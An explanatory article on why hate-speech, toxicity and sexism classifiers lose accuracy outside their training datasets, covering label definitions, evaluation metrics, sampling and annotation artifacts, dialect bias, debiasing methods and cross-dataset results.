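# Why hate-speech and toxicity classifiers fail outside their own datasets, and what adversarial and counterfactual examples reveal

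## What does a harmful-language classifier do, and what would make it robust?

A harmful-language classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text contains hate speech, toxicity, abuse or sexism. Social media platforms use these classifiers to remove posts or queue them for a human moderator. Newspapers use them to screen comments, and companies that build large language models use them to clean training text and grade the models' output. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

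Many of these classifiers do well on test data from the same dataset as their training examples, but much worse on other data. Part of the reason is that the labels' meanings are less settled than their names suggest.

### Hate speech, toxicity, abuse and sexism

Hate speech is usually the narrowest category. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of test cases for hate speech classifiers, defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. The protected characteristics include age, disability, gender identity, race, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Toxicity concerns how something is said more than whom it targets. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Abusive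 language is a looser term, which *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) uses for offensive, rude and derogatory language, including profanity, with hate speech as one variety. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a public competition on detecting sexism, defines sexism as any abuse, implicit or explicit, that targets women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another identity.

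Toxicity labels and hate-speech labels don't always match. Kirk and colleagues give "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as an example of sexism, under a heading for compliments that belittle. Nothing in it is rude, so someone labelling for toxicity would probably let it pass. Whether it is hate speech depends on whether condescension counts as abuse, and reasonable annotators will disagree about that. "Artists are parasites to our society" is plainly rude, but Röttger and colleagues label it non-hateful because artists are not a protected group. Offensive language is not a reliable sign of hate speech either. In the Twitter dataset that *THOS* (2023) introduced, about 55% of the posts labelled as hate speech contained none.

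The meaning of a label such as "hate" changes from one dataset to the next. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets and concluded that most were incompatible because their creators had defined equivalent concepts differently. In one, "offensive" and "hate speech" are mutually exclusive. In another, a large collection of Wikipedia comments, insults are supposed to be a kind of toxicity, yet 301 comments are labelled "insult" but not "toxic". Datasets also differ on who can be a victim. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, set out the definitions behind four datasets, one of which excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. A classifier that learned this definition and applied it correctly would still lose points on a dataset that protects everybody on grounds of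 race or sex.

In social science, a "construct" is the explicit definition of what one wants to measure, and an "instrument" is the tool that measures it. Hartmann and colleagues use these terms to object that researchers commonly run a toxicity instrument and then publish conclusions about hate speech.

### From posts to a decision

Kirk and colleagues documented every step in building their sexism dataset, and their process was broadly typical. They collected 34 million posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation, and 42 million comments from 24 Reddit forums where they expected sexist content, then cut each collection to one million. Labelling a random sample would have wasted most of the effort, since abuse may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post, and sexism is only part of that. So they raised the proportion of sexist posts by selecting 20,000 posts with six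 sampling techniques, which relied on keywords, Perspective's scores and the scores of an earlier sexism classifier.

Three annotators from a trained team of 19 women labelled each post, and experts decided whether a post was sexist when the three disagreed. The final dataset labels 24% of the posts as sexist. Choices like these can leave annotation artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but are not part of what the label means.

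Kirk and colleagues then divided the posts into a training part (70%), a development part (10%) and a test part (20%). A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its output matches the human labels on the training part as closely as possible. Developers compare versions of the classifier on the development part and keep the test part for the final measurement.

A classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the documentation for a comment tool that relies on Perspective, gives a default of 0.8: the tool rejects any comment that scores higher. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object or that 80% of such comments are toxic. Hartmann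 and colleagues found that researchers picked their own thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. Perspective, like most classifiers of its period, scores the text alone, with no information about who is speaking to whom, so a joke between friends and a threat from a stranger get the same score if the words are the same.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of classifier still in regular use is the bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. A common weighting scheme, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection as a whole. A simple method such as logistic regression then learns how strongly each word indicates the harmful label, and adds up the evidence. These models need little compute and are easy to inspect, but they can't distinguish "I love immigrants and hate traffic" from "I hate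 immigrants and love traffic", because both contain the same words. Developers often count short sequences of words as well, which partly fixes this problem.

BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa belong to a second family, neural networks that first learn to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text. Through this training, they learn to represent each word as numbers that depend on the words around it, so word order matters. Developers then add a small classification layer and continue training on labelled posts, which is called fine-tuning. Models of this type have long been the standard in research on harmful language.

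Large language models can classify harmful language without any labelled posts. A developer writes a prompt asking the model whether a text is hateful, with or without a definition. Specialised guard models, such as Llama Guard, take a written policy as part of the prompt. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, turned 36 English datasets into questions and answers and fine-tuned a language model of 4 billion parameters on them together. On 14 of 17 test tasks, this worked better than training the same model only on the dataset for that task.

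Adding the relevant definition to the prompt did not consistently solve the problem of definitions when Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models that accept written criteria on four datasets. Including the dataset's own definition significantly improved agreement with its labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in another 8. The remaining 12 were inconclusive. The definitions changed many individual verdicts, up to 28% of them for one model, but not reliably in the right direction.

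### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, with the following (invented) results.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful: 80 / 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags: 80 / 100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

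F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 40 / 900, or 4.4%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it misses, 20 / 100, or 20%.

Plain accuracy would be 94%, only four points higher than that of a program that labels everything harmless. Most studies therefore report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. In this example, F1 for the harmless class is 0.97 and macro F1 is 0.85. The program that labels everything harmless has 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.47.

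Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. If both error rates stay the same but only 1% of posts are harmful, as may be the case in ordinary traffic, the classifier finds 80 of the 100 harmful posts among 10,000 and flags 440 harmless ones, so precision drops from 0.67 to 0.15. A dataset in which a quarter of the posts are sexist will therefore overstate how often a flag is right where harmful posts are rarer.

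The threshold matters just as much, because lowering it catches more abuse but also flags more innocent posts. AUC measures performance without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) prefer AUC for comparisons across datasets, arguing that the threshold can be reset later with a small amount of labelled data. That is reasonable for research, but a classifier with a good AUC can still make bad decisions at the threshold a platform uses.

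A classifier harms the targets of abuse when it misses that abuse, and harms speakers when it flags their harmless posts. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call these errors under-moderation and over-moderation. They collect evidence that both affect some groups more than others, a difference that an overall error rate doesn't show. Wrongful flags disproportionately affect speakers of African-American English, people who write about disability and people who answer hate by quoting it. Some groups face both errors, as when the services tested missed veiled hate against LGBTQIA+ people and also flagged harmless posts about them.

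How to weigh missed hate speech against false flags is a policy decision that can't be settled by a metric alone. On one dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, Paschalides and colleagues found that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct. GPT-6 Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. Sol has the higher macro F1, but a platform that is mostly concerned about missing abuse, and has moderators to review the flags, might still prefer Luna.

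### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

A fair test uses held-out data, meaning posts not used in training. An in-domain test takes these posts from the same dataset as the training posts, so both sets share a platform, period, search keywords, annotators and definition of harmful language. An out-of-domain test uses a different dataset, where some or all of these differ. Researchers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later applied to.

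Keeping the test data separate from the training data takes some care. The contributors to one dataset deliberately wrote slightly altered copies of existing texts. Paschalides and colleagues had to discard 14.7% of its training texts because these were copies or variants of texts held back for testing and validation.

With that precaution in place, DistilBERT reached a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 when tested on posts from the same dataset it was trained on. The version trained on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments scored 0.27 on the HateCheck cases, where labelling every case harmless would score 0.24. It is fairly clear why the in-domain score gives so little warning of this. As Röttger and colleagues point out, gaps and biases in a training set recur in a test set drawn from the same data, so a crude rule that works on one also works on the other. The out-of-domain score is harder to interpret.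 Definitions, sources and annotators all change together, so the drop alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

### Two kinds of small edit

Editing a text is a more controlled experiment because it changes one thing and leaves the rest the same. Researchers call a small edit a perturbation. There are two kinds, and a classifier should respond to them in opposite ways.

A robust classifier changes its answer when an edit changes the correct label, and only then. For example, HateCheck includes the hateful sentence "I hate immigrants". Swapping two neighbouring letters in "hate" is a label-preserving edit, because readers still understand the sentence and it is still hateful. Replacing "hate" with "love" is a label-changing edit, because the sentence becomes non-hateful, though its characters are almost the same. The original and the "love" version form a contrast pair, which is two nearly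 identical texts with different correct labels.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) formally define the two corresponding failures in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. Let x be a text that the classifier gets right, x′ its edited version, f the classifier's answer and O the correct label.

- A fickle error: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The meaning stayed and the answer changed.
- An obstinate error: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The meaning changed and the answer stayed.

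A classifier can get better at ignoring edits that don't change the correct label while getting worse at detecting edits that do. In the extreme case, a program that calls every text harmless is never misled by a harmless edit, but it misses every edit that turns a harmless text into a harmful one. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this when they trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The training cut the rate at which synonym swaps fooled the model from 36% to 11%. But it raised the rate for swaps of a word for its opposite, which should have changed the answer, from 56% to 63%. They found the same pattern with RoBERTa, and on a second task that involved recognising duplicate questions. They couldn't measure the trade-off for toxicity because the models failed almost every label-changing test from the start. The evidence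 therefore comes from related tasks, though there is no obvious reason why harmful language should be different.

The CheckList method, from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), provides a type of test for each requirement. An invariance test makes an edit that preserves the correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should shift the prediction in a known direction and checks that it does. Both work on unlabelled text because the tester only compares the predictions before and after the edit.

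Whether an edit preserves the label depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Replacing "artists" with the name of a religious group in "Artists are parasites to our society" turns a non-hateful sentence into hate speech under the HateCheck definition. Under Perspective's definition of toxicity, the label doesn't change, because both versions are rude. A classifier that gives the same answer to both versions therefore passes a test of toxicity detection but fails a test of hate speech detection.

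## Where do misleading patterns in the datasets come from?

Annotation artifacts enter a dataset when its creators choose the posts and when annotators label them. Adding more ordinary posts may solve the problem if the selection is skewed but the labels are right. It won't help if the labels are wrong and the new posts are labelled the same way.

### Search terms and topics

Abuse is so rare that dataset creators have to search for it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six widely used datasets and found two approaches. In boosted random sampling, creators take a random sample and then raise the share of abuse, for instance by adding posts from users who had been blocked for personal attacks. In biased sampling, they search from the start for words or pages that they expect to attract abuse, so their choices largely determine the topics.

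Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy used biased sampling for a collection of about 16,000 tweets, which was then the most popular dataset in the field. Their search brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a lot of these were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

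PMI(word, abusive) = log [ P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

The top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In another Twitter dataset, which Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues built from something closer to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, swear words or slurs.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive.

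The same words had raised the classifier's score on its own dataset. Deleting 25 topic words reduced macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and deleting the 17 search terms instead reduced it to 0.76. Among the search terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism" predicted abusive tweets and "gamergate" predicted harmless ones. These drops probably understate how much the classifier relied on such words, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words.

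This also explains why one dataset's published score is unexpectedly high. Implicit abuse, such as stereotypes and sarcasm, should be harder for a classifier to detect than abuse that contains insults. The scores fit this expectation in five of the six datasets, falling from 0.88 where 77% of the abusive posts contained an abusive word to 0.70 where only 33% did. The Waseem and Hovy dataset scored 0.80 although only 44% of its abusive posts contained such a word, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognize posts about sport, which made it appear to detect veiled sexism.

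The football problem also occurs in other datasets. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In another, common Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

Search terms affect what kind of harmful language a dataset contains, as well as its topics. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) found that keyword searches raise the share of offensive posts but lower the share of those posts that are abusive. For example, Thomas Davidson and colleagues started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech to build a dataset of 24,783 tweets, published in 2017. Annotators labelled only 6% of the tweets as hate speech and 77% as merely offensive. People use slurs and swear words for many purposes, and a keyword search collects posts regardless of purpose. The effect is milder if the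 search terms are not offensive in themselves, but such terms again tie the dataset to topics such as football.

### A few prolific authors

Waseem and Hovy's dataset had a second flaw, which the text and labels alone didn't reveal. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning how three people write.

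In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete calculated how well a program could score just by recognising who wrote each tweet. Some tweets had disappeared by the time they downloaded the dataset in late 2018, so their figures differ slightly from those for the full dataset. Two accounts had written 65% of the remaining hateful tweets. A program that recognised those two accounts perfectly, labelled everything from one as sexist and everything from the other as racist, and labelled all other tweets as harmless would reach a macro F1 of 0.87 without any ability to recognise hate speech.

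They then re-examined two neural networks with reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this dataset and found that mistakes in the experiments had inflated both scores. One team had learned its word representations from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. The other had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both. Correcting these mistakes reduced macro F1 to 0.73 and 0.80.

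When Arango and colleagues also made sure that no account appeared in both the training and the test part, macro F1 fell to 0.44 and 0.35, and the two systems found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. This comparison is harsh because it merges sexism and racism into one class, and because one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets. That account had to go into the training part, which left very few racist tweets to test on. Even so, the scores of a system that had learned to recognise hate speech would not have fallen this far.

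To fix this, they kept at most 250 tweets per account in each class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. On a third dataset, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one system and 0.62 for the other, even though the new training set was half the size. However, 42% of the tweets in the third dataset are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.59. The retrained systems had mainly become much more likely to flag tweets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the original training set was bad, but much weaker evidence that the new one was good.

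### Identity terms

Some words are associated with toxicity because of how people use them. A team at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API, trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also over-represented in toxic comments, while "atheist" and "feminist" were not.

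An invented example shows how such an imbalance turns into a false alarm. Of 10,000 comments, 1,000 are toxic. An identity term appears in 60 of the toxic comments and 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio tells us how much more common the term is among toxic comments:

(60 / 1,000) / (90 / 9,000) = 6% / 1% = 6

Before we read a comment, the odds that it is toxic are 1,000 to 9,000, or 1/9, a probability of 10%. Seeing the identity term multiplies the odds by 6, to 6/9, a probability of 40%. Counting gives the same answer, since 60 of the 150 comments with the term are toxic.

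Suppose the comment also contains an ordinary word, perhaps "you", that is twice as common in toxic comments as in other comments. If the two words occur independently within each class, the odds double again, to 12/9, and the probability becomes 57%. A classifier with the usual threshold of 50% now flags the comment, though neither word is abusive.

For someone who could see only those two words, 57% would be the right estimate on this dataset. But the estimate ignores the rest of the sentence, and it depends on the dataset's mix of comments, which other places don't share. On a support forum for gay teenagers, the term might be equally common in toxic and harmless comments. Its likelihood ratio there would be 1, but the classifier would still multiply the odds by 6.

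The real imbalance may have been worse than the invented one. About 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' test sample were toxic. Combined with their rounded frequencies for "gay", this implies that roughly 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic. A classifier with a 50% threshold could therefore label a comment toxic because of that word alone.

Dixon and colleagues confirmed this cause by rebalancing the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, so that the toxic share of texts containing each over-represented term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on template sentences containing identity terms, and added up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall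 rate. The total fell by 29%, and AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.959 instead of 0.960). Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help, so the improvement didn't come just from having more text.

### Dialect and the annotators' judgement

The labels in these cases could all be correct, but labels on tweets in African American English are in doubt. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used an automatic dialect detector to estimate how likely each tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets was to be in African American English. In both datasets, annotators were more likely to have labelled a tweet offensive or abusive when the detector gave it a higher probability of being in that dialect (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35).

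Classifiers trained on these labels widened the difference. The one trained on the Davidson data wrongly marked 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the variety that the detector associates with white users. These errors are measured against the annotators' labels, which were already skewed in the same direction. The classifier trained on the Founta data also made the opposite mistake more often for white-aligned English, failing to flag 30% of the tweets that annotators had called abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4% for African American English.

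*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested, and the bias tended to persist among tweets that contained the same keywords. Even if keyword searches collected more offensive tweets in one dialect than in the other, that probably doesn't fully explain the bias.

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which workers rated 1,351 tweets. They told some workers each tweet's likely dialect or asked them to consider the author's likely race. Workers given neither kind of information rated whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone at 0.55 on average, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). With either kind, the average was 0.44. Workers' ratings of whether the tweet offended them personally were significantly lower only when the instructions mentioned race.

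So the labels depend partly on what annotators know about the speaker, and for most datasets they see only the text. But the experiment doesn't show which ratings were correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Speakers of the dialect would be better judges of what its expressions mean.

This kind of bias is harder to notice than the football problem because the test labels contain it too. A classifier therefore scores higher if it repeats the annotators' misreadings than if it avoids them.

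### Annotators' habits, and labels from machines

Individual annotators can leave patterns too. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions and inference problems written by paid workers. A BERT model could often predict from the text alone which of the most productive workers had written an example. On one dataset, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points when the test examples came from workers who had written none of the training examples.

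To check whether the new workers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took each of the most productive workers in turn, moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into the training set, and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets, which suggests that it had been lower because the model hadn't trained on that worker's examples. It hardly changed on the third dataset, which was by far the largest.

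None of these datasets concerns harmful language, and most hate speech annotators label posts that other people wrote. Their labels can reflect habits of judgement, such as treating all swearing as abuse, but not a writing style. The finding applies more directly to datasets whose contributors write hateful texts themselves to fool a classifier. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from people who did not help produce the training set, which would also be sensible when annotators only label posts.

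This problem is most extreme when labels come from a machine, because one system with one set of biases labels everything. In their 2025 audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues report that studies of online platforms often use Perspective as a form of ground truth. They also found that the five services they tested, including Perspective, frequently rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. A classifier trained on scores from one of these services would probably learn to rely on the same terms. It would still look accurate if its developers tested it on more scores from that service.

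When language models label posts, the prompt is another source of variation. Paschalides and colleagues found that changing the prompt can alter many labels, so two teams using the same model could get noticeably different results. Agreement with a model's labels therefore shows little about accuracy unless people have checked a sample of them.

### Spurious and core features

Identity terms can't be sorted into spurious features, which merely happen to go with the label, and core features, which belong to the construct itself, although a word like "football" can.

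To apply the HateCheck definition, a classifier has to detect whether a text mentions a protected group. But the definition also requires an attack on that group, and most sentences that mention Muslims are harmless. Toxicity doesn't depend on the target, so for toxicity classifiers the identity term is much closer to a purely spurious feature.

A bag-of-words model can't represent how "Muslim" combines with the words around it, because it treats the word as the same evidence in every sentence. BERT can, but it will only learn to do so if the training data contain enough harmless uses of "Muslim" that relying on the word alone causes many errors.

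Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tested the effect of removing identity terms from a classifier's input. They trained bag-of-words and BERT classifiers on posts from Gab, then measured false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained one of 25 such terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech, except in quotations. Deleting the terms from all texts reduced the bag-of-words model's false alarms from 24% to 10% of the articles, but its F1 on Gab posts also fell, from 0.60 to 0.53. If the terms had been purely spurious, deleting them should have lowered F1 only slightly on a sound test. But some of the drop may reflect shortcuts that worked on Gab, since the training and test posts came from the same network.

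Swear words are a similar case because people also swear for emphasis or to express closeness, as Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They therefore divide words into three groups: neutral identity terms, identity terms that may be offensive (including reclaimed slurs), and general profanity. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) compared such words across platforms in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* and also treated spurious identity terms separately from other spurious words.

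### Removing artifacts without new examples

Collecting and labelling new posts is expensive, so researchers have tried to get better classifiers out of the data they already have.

Kennedy and colleagues penalised BERT for relying on identity terms, which is gentler than deleting them. Their method first estimates how much a word w contributes to the verdict on a text x. It replaces the nearby words with alternatives that a language model suggests, and measures how much the score for "hate" changes on average when w is hidden:

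φ(w) = average of [score(x) − score(x without w)]

Varying the nearby words separates the effect of the term itself from the effect of the phrase around it. During training, the method adds the squares of these contributions, for all the identity terms in the text, to the ordinary error:

total loss = classification error + α × sum of φ(w)²

A larger α means a heavier penalty. The model can still use an identity term together with its context, but pays for reacting to the term alone. These are the averages over ten training runs on the Gab data:

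| BERT classifier | F1 on Gab posts | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 22% |
| Identity terms deleted | 0.63 | 10% |
| Light penalty (α = 0.1) | 0.70 | 17% |
| Heavy penalty (α = 1) | 0.67 | 10% |

The heavy penalty removed about as many false alarms as deletion and kept most of the classifier's ability to detect hate. The small differences in F1 between the penalised and unchanged models are within the variation from run to run. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the unchanged classifier wrongly flagged only 8% of the articles, and the heavy penalty reduced this to 5%. This is a real gain for a method that takes little effort, but it only works for terms that someone has thought to list.

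Zhou and colleagues had less success with more general methods on the Founta dataset. In one, they trained a simple model, given only the profanity in each tweet, alongside a full model given all the text. The simple model accounts for what swear words can predict, which pushes the full model to learn from other evidence. They discarded the simple model after training. This method reduced the false positive rate on tweets with profanity from 65% to 44%, but it also lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 94% to 90% and raised the false positive rate on tweets with neutral identity terms from 10% to 14%.

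Another method was to train only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that shortcuts can solve the easy ones. Accuracy stayed at 94%, and the false positive rate fell to 6% for neutral identity terms but remained at 62% for profanity. Training on the easiest third gave similar reductions, even though swear words and identity terms predicted the label more strongly in that subset than in the full dataset. The strength of the association in the data therefore doesn't by itself determine how biased the classifier will be.

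Neither approach reduced dialect bias much. The ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless tweets in African American English. Training with a companion model that saw only the dialect reduced this to 16.1%, and training on the hardest third reduced it to 13.7%. However, on tweets whose authors had reported their race, the classifier trained on the hardest third flagged tweets by Black authors 1.84 times as often as tweets by white authors, up from 1.74 times for the ordinary classifier.

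Zhou and colleagues got a better result by changing the labels. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. This affected 954 tweets, or 12% of the toxic tweets in African American English. The false positive rate fell to 12.7%, and the ratio between Black and white authors fell to 1.53. F1 dropped by less than one point. Because the test set kept its old labels, some of the apparent mistakes may have been corrections.

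The researchers presented this as a demonstration and warned against using it in practice. They checked 50 of the new labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average. GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English in training, and the researchers recommended asking speakers of the dialect to do the labelling.

Masking spurious words so that the model can't see them doesn't fully fix artifacts that come from the choice of posts. Ramponi and Tonelli found that masking was a strong baseline for fairness, but robustness remained hard to achieve, both with methods aimed at such words and with general ones. Masking "football" stops a classifier from using the word, but it doesn't teach the classifier what sexism looks like in tweets about other subjects. If the dataset contains few sexist tweets about other subjects, someone has to find or write more.

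## How much performance is lost on other sources, years and languages?

Classifiers built on BERT usually score much lower on other datasets than on the ones they were trained on. Larger language models often lose less, but not reliably. The published drops rarely measure only how much worse a classifier is at recognising hate speech in the new data, because some differences between datasets would lower even a perfect classifier's score.

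### What changes between two datasets

Let x be a text and y its label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless.

The distribution of texts, p(x), can change. For example, a classifier trained on tweets about football commentators may have to classify posts about immigration from another platform, with different slang.

The labelling rule, p(y|x), is the probability that annotators call a given text harmful. It can differ between datasets even if they contain the same posts, for example when swearing is labelled harmful in one but only attacks on protected groups are in the other.

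The share of harmful posts, p(y), can also change. It may be 30% in a dataset and below 1% on the platform the posts came from. This change partly depends on the others, since a stricter labelling rule or a calmer mix of texts makes harmful posts rarer.

Testing on another dataset usually changes all of this at once. The labelling rule alone can lower the scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 posts include 100 that attack a protected group and another 200 that are merely offensive. Dataset A labels all 300 as harmful, and dataset B labels only the 100. A classifier that applies A's rule perfectly will flag 200 posts that B labels harmless. Its precision and macro F1 are both 1.0 on A, but on B they are 0.33 and 0.69, although the posts are identical.

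The model did what A's creators asked when it produced those 200 flags, so they aren't model errors, and more training on A wouldn't help. They are still a practical problem for a platform that wants B's rule, and the remedy is to give the classifier that rule through new labels or a written policy.

### The same classifier where abuse is rare

The effect of p(y) is easy to calculate. Take a classifier that catches 85% of harmful posts and flags 5% of harmless ones. If π is the share of harmful posts, then

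precision = 0.85π / (0.85π + 0.05(1 − π))

For 10,000 posts, this gives:

| Share of harmful posts | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 250 | 94% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 850 | 450 | 65% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% | 0.61 |

The classifier distinguishes harmful posts from harmless ones equally well in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds that a post is harmful by 17 (0.85 / 0.05), but when only 1% of posts are harmful, this raises the odds from 1:99 to just 17:99. For half its flags to be correct in that case, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

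Macro F1 falls by almost 0.3 in this table only because harmful posts are rarer. Recall and AUC don't change as long as the harmful posts and the harmless posts each look the same as before. A drop in recall or AUC is therefore better evidence that the texts or the labelling rule have changed in a way the classifier can't handle.

### From one Twitter dataset to another

The two neural networks that Arango and colleagues re-examined in 2019 also failed on new data. Trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, both had a macro F1 of 0.47 on a dataset about hate against immigrants and women, 26 and 32 points below their corrected scores on the original dataset.

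The comparison is rough because sexism and racism are separate classes in the corrected scores but merged in the new ones. The systems found only 13% of the hateful tweets in the new dataset. This share, called recall, doesn't depend on how common hateful tweets are, so the low figure must come from the texts or the labelling rule.

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a broader test with BERT. They used four English Twitter datasets: the Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and Founta collections, and OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets labelled for offensive language. They reduced every label to abusive or not abusive, trained a model on each dataset and tested it on all four. These are the macro F1 scores:

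| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

On average, the models scored 0.88 on their own dataset and 0.70 on the others. But some datasets are easier than others, and the OLID model did much better on the Founta tweets than on its own test set. Comparing scores within a column accounts for this, because it shows how much a model loses relative to one trained for that test. The Davidson and OLID models lost almost nothing on the Founta tweets, and the Founta model lost only 0.03 on OLID.

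Shared collection methods may explain some of this success. The Davidson and Founta datasets both include tweets found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech, so a classifier that relied on those terms would have done well on both.

The Waseem and Hovy dataset differs from the others. Twitter had removed so many of its posts that Swamy and colleagues could retrieve only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets, so their model learned to detect sexism and almost nothing else. They tested it on the Davidson tweets, where any offensive language counted as abusive and 77% of the tweets had that label. Its accuracy was 56%, whereas labelling every tweet abusive would have scored 77%. Most of this shortfall is probably due to a difference in what the two sets of labels mean.

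### Larger models on datasets they haven't seen

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, still described generalisation across datasets as a challenge and asked how far it depends on the model. Results from 2026 suggest that it depends a great deal on the model and also on the training data.

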